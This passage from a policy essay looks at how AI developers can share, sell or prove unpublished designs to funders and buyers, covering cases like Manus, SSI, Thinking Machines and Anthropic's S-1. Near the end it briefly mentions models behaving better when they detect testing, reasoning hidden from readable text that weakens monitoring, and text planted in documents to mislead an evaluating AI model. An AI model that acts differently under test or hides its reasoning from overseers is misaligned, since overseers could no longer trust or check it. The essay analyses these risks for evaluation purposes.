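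The agency gave no detailed reasons. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks it was concerned about the transfer of AI technology, data and skilled people to an American company, and that it saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. Moving the company did not protect the sale, because the technology came from China.

By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August, Tencent and other early shareholders bought the company back (Caixin, *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it.

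The Chinese government therefore recovered the company, and Meta lost the people who knew most about the technology. But Meta's engineers had worked with Manus for several months, and no order could remove what they had learned. In June, Meta had still not explained how it would show that none of the technology remained in its systems. A private developer has far less power than the Chinese government, so it should expect to recover even less from a recipient.

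The case also shows why state limits can't reliably replace safety terms. According to Zhou, China wanted to protect its data and its position in a technological competition with the United States. A government with those aims may stop a careful foreign company from getting a design but let a careless domestic one use it.

### Reputation and repeated dealing

Supporters of sharing, including many venture investors, can accept most of these weaknesses and still argue that fear of a ruined reputation keeps recipients honest. A large company needs start-ups to trust it with their plans, and engineers who leak secrets may struggle to find work. Recipients can lose business faster than a court could rule against them, because founders don't need proof of wrongdoing to stop dealing with an investor.

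The argument is sound for many ordinary investors. Suppose a venture firm's reputation is worth $10 million a year and the firm expects to stay in business for ten years. If it betrayed a founder to make $40 million, it would risk losing $100 million, ignoring interest. The betrayal would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 40%.

But that chance may be far below 40% for a training method that nobody can see in use, so reputation, like the law, depends on detection to deter misuse. Reputation also does not deter a recipient that no longer needs anyone's trust. A company that expects a stolen method to make it the first to build AGI may not care whether start-ups will deal with it afterwards, and a company close to bankruptcy may not either.

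Some recipients are also too important to punish. Microsoft ran its unapproved test in India in late 2022, and OpenAI accepted another $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023. OpenAI's directors may have been unhappy about the test, but OpenAI had few other ways to pay for its computing.

There are few public cases of investors or licensees misusing an AI developer's unpublished designs. This is only weak evidence that most recipients are honest, because undetected misuse would leave the same public record. Semafor's failure to find a Microsoft rival to GPT-4 in 2024 is also consistent with honesty. Reputation and an NDA may well be enough to restrain a small fund with no data centres, since it would gain little by cheating and could not build a frontier system.

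A company's good reputation for keeping secrets is also weak evidence that it builds systems carefully. A licensee could keep a design completely secret, comply with its contract and still release a dangerous system because it rushed.

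## Whether a funder or buyer can judge a design without seeing it

A developer that doubts that restrictions will protect its design can keep the design secret and offer other evidence that the work is good. Economists have studied how inventors sell ideas that the law doesn't protect. Two AI companies have raised billions of dollars while telling the public very little about their research. Buyers can check a design's performance without learning how it works, but they often need to know more to judge whether it is safe.

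### The threat to sell to a rival

Anton and Yao (1994) found in *Expropriation and Inventions* that even an inventor with little money can expect a sizable share of an unprotected idea's value after showing it to a buyer, although, as Arrow pointed out, the inventor then seems to have nothing left to sell. The inventor can show one company the whole idea for free and then threaten to take it to a competitor.

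Suppose a training method is worth $100 million to a company if no competitor has it, but only $30 million to each of two competitors if both have it. If the first company sees the method and then refuses to pay, the inventor could sell it to the second company for up to $30 million, and the first company would lose $70 million. The first company does better by paying the inventor about $30 million to stay silent, for example as a share of the profits it earns only while no competitor has the method. The inventor's threat to sell is believable because the inventor would make money by carrying it out.

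This threat is weaker, or fails entirely, if the developer fears what the second company would do with the method. If the developer thinks that company would do $50 million worth of harm, it won't sell to it for $30 million, and a first company that knows this can pay nothing. If it puts the harm at $20 million, it would gain only $10 million by selling, so it can expect only about $10 million from the first company. A reputation for caution therefore lowers the price a developer can get. The developer could instead threaten to sell to a careful competitor, if one has enough money. But it would still have to show the first company everything, so this doesn't help if the first company is the one it fears.

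An inventor can also ask for a contract before revealing anything, with payment only if the idea makes money. Anton and Yao's later review, *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005), notes that buyers offer little under such contracts when many sellers have nothing of value and the seller can't put much capital at risk.

### Revealing part of an idea

In *The Sale of Ideas*, Anton and Yao (2002) modeled an inventor with know-how to sell and two companies trying to develop the same product. A company profits only if it alone succeeds. The inventor reveals part of the know-how to both companies, and they bid for the rest. The inventor also puts up some of its own money, which goes to the winning bidder if that bidder makes no profit.

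Suppose two companies are bidding, and being the only one to succeed is worth $100 million. Each has a 20% chance of success without help and would have a 60% chance with the inventor's full know-how. An inventor who can risk $5 million reveals enough to raise both companies' chances to 50%. The winning bidder then promises the inventor $45 million if it alone succeeds, and the inventor loses $5 million otherwise. With the rest of the know-how, the winner has a 60% chance of success, and the other company has a 50% chance of failure, so the winner's chance of succeeding alone is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The inventor can expect 0.3 × $45 million − 0.7 × $5 million, which is $10 million.

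The bidders can trust the inventor because the inventor gains nothing by bluffing. An inventor whose know-how was worth only a 50% chance could reveal all of it and pretend to have more. The inventor would then expect 0.25 × $45 million − 0.75 × $5 million, or $7.5 million, the same amount as from being honest.

| Money the inventor can risk | Each company's chance of success after the free disclosure | Inventor's expected payment |
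|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $0 |
| $5 million | 50% | $10 million |
| $10 million | 40% | $20 million |
| $15 million | 30% | $30 million |

An inventor with no money has to reveal everything and earns nothing, while one who can risk close to $20 million has to reveal almost nothing. The same may be true of AI developers, and if so, the poorest are under the most pressure to show their designs. Disclosing designs for free is also a safety problem, because the disclosure convinces bidders only if they can use it, and the losing bidder keeps what it learned.

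In their 2005 review, Anton and Yao found that an inventor whose idea is partly protected does better by selling the protected part first and using the proceeds as a stake when selling the rest. An AI developer could similarly sell access to a model it runs itself, then use the income to guarantee its claims and so reveal less of the design.

### Safe Superintelligence

In a 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever described the danger of sharing AI designs with someone who has enough hardware. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which raised $1 billion that September at a $5 billion valuation. The next year it raised about $2 billion more at a $30 billion valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. SSI had about 20 employees and planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence.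 Job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocked signals.

Sutskever told associates that he was not using OpenAI's methods and had found a "different mountain to climb" that was showing early signs of promise. A partner at a venture firm that had not invested said everyone was curious what the insight was. SSI's investors may have heard more in private, so its fundraising shows only that a company can raise billions without a product or a public explanation. The investors were paying largely for Sutskever's record, which includes work on the GPT models and on AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom.

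Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced in July 2026 that it had invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research" (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's newest systems would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SiliconANGLE reported that Bloomberg put the deal at multiple billions of dollars. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total fundraising at $7 billion. If the earlier rounds came to $3 billion, Nvidia's share would be about $4 billion.

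Financial investors in SSI apparently accepted secrecy, but Nvidia, a large supplier with its own AI researchers, asked to see the research before it invested. Nvidia will probably learn more, because the companies plan to use SSI's insights to improve Nvidia's computing systems. They did not announce what Nvidia had seen or what limits it had accepted. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Alphabet, which competes with SSI in AI, is also an investor, but this does not show that Alphabet has seen the research.

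SSI had not released a product by August, when Globes reported that it might soon do so. SSI's first chief executive, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta the year before.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. That July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a product. One investor who heard her pitch told The Information that she had described a company with the best AI people but had said she couldn't answer questions.

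The company released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. It lets customers fine-tune open models, so investors could now judge some of the company's work by using it. But one co-founder left for Meta that month, and in January 2026 OpenAI hired back two others, including the chief technology officer. Investors who had paid for the team lost part of it. Two months later Nvidia said it had made a "significant investment" in the company and agreed to supply at least one gigawatt of its newest systems.

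Investors in both companies could rely on the founders' records of leading research at OpenAI, much as MIRI's donors could rely on its earlier papers. An unknown researcher with an equally good method probably could not raise $2 billion without explaining it. Nobody has counted the founders who failed to raise money because they would not explain their work.

### What a public offering reveals

A company can also raise money from the public without showing anyone its designs. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, it has to file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement describes the company's business, finances, main owners and the risks to investors, but does not have to include trade secrets such as a training recipe. Investors can sue over false statements, which makes the filing more reliable than a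 sales pitch.

The company also has to file its important contracts. It can redact terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential. It doesn't have to ask the SEC first, but it must mark the redactions, and the SEC can ask for the full text. A cloud company's right to see all of a developer's research might well be material, so readers could learn of that right, but the list of methods the cloud company had already seen might be immaterial and therefore redacted.

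Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing in June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October. In the 335-page filing, it warned that outsiders or employees might steal its models and other intellectual property (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also disclosed computing contracts, including one to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and others worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). It warned that the big cloud companies it relies on also compete with it through their own models (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

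Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The lack of votes limits the partners' power over the company, but not necessarily their access to its research. They could get that access through a separate contract, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

The filing does show rivals something about Anthropic's direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI. Knowing that plan does not tell a competitor how to carry it out. Mowshowitz also calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A developer with that much money can more easily refuse an investor who insists on seeing its methods.

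OpenAI has filed a confidential draft too, but the commentator Michael Parekh wrote in October that its offering was now expected in 2027. Until OpenAI files publicly, outsiders can't use the draft to check what Microsoft or any other partner may see.

### Demonstrations and tests

A demonstration is the quickest way for a developer to show that a system can do something, but the developer chooses the task and may show only the best of many attempts. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to live video and speech, but Google had given it still images and written prompts. A live demonstration is harder to fake, but the audience still can't tell how often the system fails or what it cost to build.

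The buyer learns more if it can send the system its own questions through an interface while the developer keeps the model. It can choose problems the developer has never seen and repeat them to measure reliability. But the developer could secretly be using another company's model or having people help with the answers. A buyer that asks enough questions can also train its own model on the answers, as at least one cloud company planned to do with its partner's outputs. The developer can limit the number of questions to reduce that risk.

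An interface is less useful when the product is a training method. If a start-up claims to cut training compute by 40%, the finished model's answers won't show whether that is true. The start-up could instead train two small models to the same performance, one with the method and one without, on machines that the buyer meters. The buyer would see the saving without seeing the code, but still wouldn't know whether the method works on a model a thousand times larger. Gains found in small models often shrink in larger ones.

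### Independent experts and clean teams

The parties can also hire an expert who reads the design under an NDA and gives the buyer only an opinion. In the earlier example, one in ten claimed methods worked, and a working one saved the company $40 million. Suppose the expert correctly judges 90% of the methods that work and 90% of those that don't. Out of 100 methods, the expert will approve 9 of the 10 that work and 9 of the 90 that don't, so an approved method has a 50% chance of working. After a favourable opinion, the company could offer up to $20 million instead of $4 million.

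If a second expert also independently approves the method, the chance that it works rises to 90%, and the company could offer up to $36 million. But experts trained in the same places may make the same mistakes, so a second opinion may add less than this.

An expert who assesses a new training method still knows it afterwards, and the people best able to judge it often work for competitors. In their 2005 review, Anton and Yao suggest that a venture capital firm could assess an idea for a buyer because the firm has less reason to steal it. This applies to a venture firm with no AI laboratory, unless it owns shares in a rival.

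A clean team does similar work, but the buyer chooses its members. The buyer may therefore trust its conclusions more, but the developer may have less confidence that it will keep the design secret. The developer can ask for a team of outside advisers, or for a promise that any of the buyer's staff on the team won't work on competing models for a year or two. Under either arrangement, the buyer can learn whether the code matches the claims and whether the developer owns it, without its engineers learning enough to start building the design.

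### Staged disclosure and escrow

A developer can divide a design into parts and reveal each one after the buyer has paid for the previous one. The buyer can then check that the first parts work before paying for the rest. This staged disclosure suits a long training pipeline with many separate improvements, but not a method that fits in two sentences, because the first useful hint may give away the whole idea.

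Escrow helps guard against a buyer losing access later. The developer deposits its code and documents with a neutral company, which releases them to the buyer only if a specified event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Software customers have used this arrangement for decades. The escrow company can check that the deposit is complete and that the code runs, but the buyer learns nothing about why it works.

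In 2019, Microsoft wanted to be able to continue OpenAI's work if their partnership ended, and an escrow agreement might have met that need. But releasing a dangerous design when its developer goes bankrupt is a bad idea, because the developer would no longer have the staff or money to enforce any limits on its use. The parties could name a careful third organisation to receive the design instead, although a buyer would pay less for that arrangement.

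### Computation on protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and produce a signed record of which program ran. With such a processor, a buyer could supply secret test questions and a developer could supply a secret model. Both would receive only the score, and neither would see what the other supplied.

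The record identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. Someone still has to read the code to check that it is a real model and not, for example, a program that looks up answers. The hardware's protection can also be broken. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, so the buyer and developer should keep the machine somewhere neither of them controls.

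A buyer might one day have an AI model read the design inside the sealed area, answer a few agreed questions and then be erased. Unlike a human expert, the model would keep no memory of the method. It would have to understand new research as well as a good researcher does, and the developer might hide text in the documents to mislead it. Long answers could also reveal the design, so the parties would have to keep them short.

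### Why a safety buyer needs to know more

A buyer interested only in performance can learn a great deal from tests. By asking 3,000 representative questions, it can estimate how often the system answers correctly to within about two percentage points. Tests can miss serious failures, which may be much rarer than wrong answers. If none occurs in 3,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 failures a day in a system that handles 10 million daily requests. The system may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

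The design can explain failures that tests miss and show whether people will be able to monitor the system. For example, Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) describes reports that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lowers cost and improves performance but moves some of the model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal calculations. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was among those who criticised the design because it could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

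A customer who tested such a model through an interface could see better answers at a lower price. They might also see some readable reasoning and wrongly assume that it was all of the model's reasoning. To check, they would need to know something about the architecture.

A funder or buyer may not need to see the whole design. A developer could disclose whether a model reasons outside readable text, and let an independent expert check the code, without revealing how it trained the model. That disclosure might still help a competitor, but much less than the training recipe would.

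It is harder for a donor to judge what harm a method could do, because a small prototype's test scores are weak evidence of what a richer organisation could build with the same method. Someone has to understand why the method works. A licensee that plans to build its own system needs to know even more, including which safety measures failed and what dangerous behaviour the developer saw in training. Sharing the method but withholding those findings makes an accident more likely.

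### Embedded outside evaluators

Outside evaluators working inside a developer could answer some of these questions over a long period. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever other companies did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Unlike an expert who visits once, an evaluator who stays for months can watch training runs, read internal test results and notice when the developer changes its methods. An investor could ask evaluators whether the developer follows its own safety policy, or whether a new architecture is harder to monitor, and make further funding depend on the answers.

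Funders and buyers can rely on outside evaluators only if the evaluators can see unreleased models, can report problems without the developer's approval, and have an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. Even then, the evaluators could tell an investor that a method seems safe when this developer uses it, but not that the investor's own engineers would use it safely.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken some steps since September. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's S-1 as confirming that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if others did not, although it wanted any slowing of AI development to apply across the industry. OpenAI announced its arrangements around the time of Anthropic's public offering later that autumn. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded", and in *AI #197* he wrote that the company was allowing "at least some form"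 of embedded evaluators. His wording suggests that they may have less access than Altman's promise implied.
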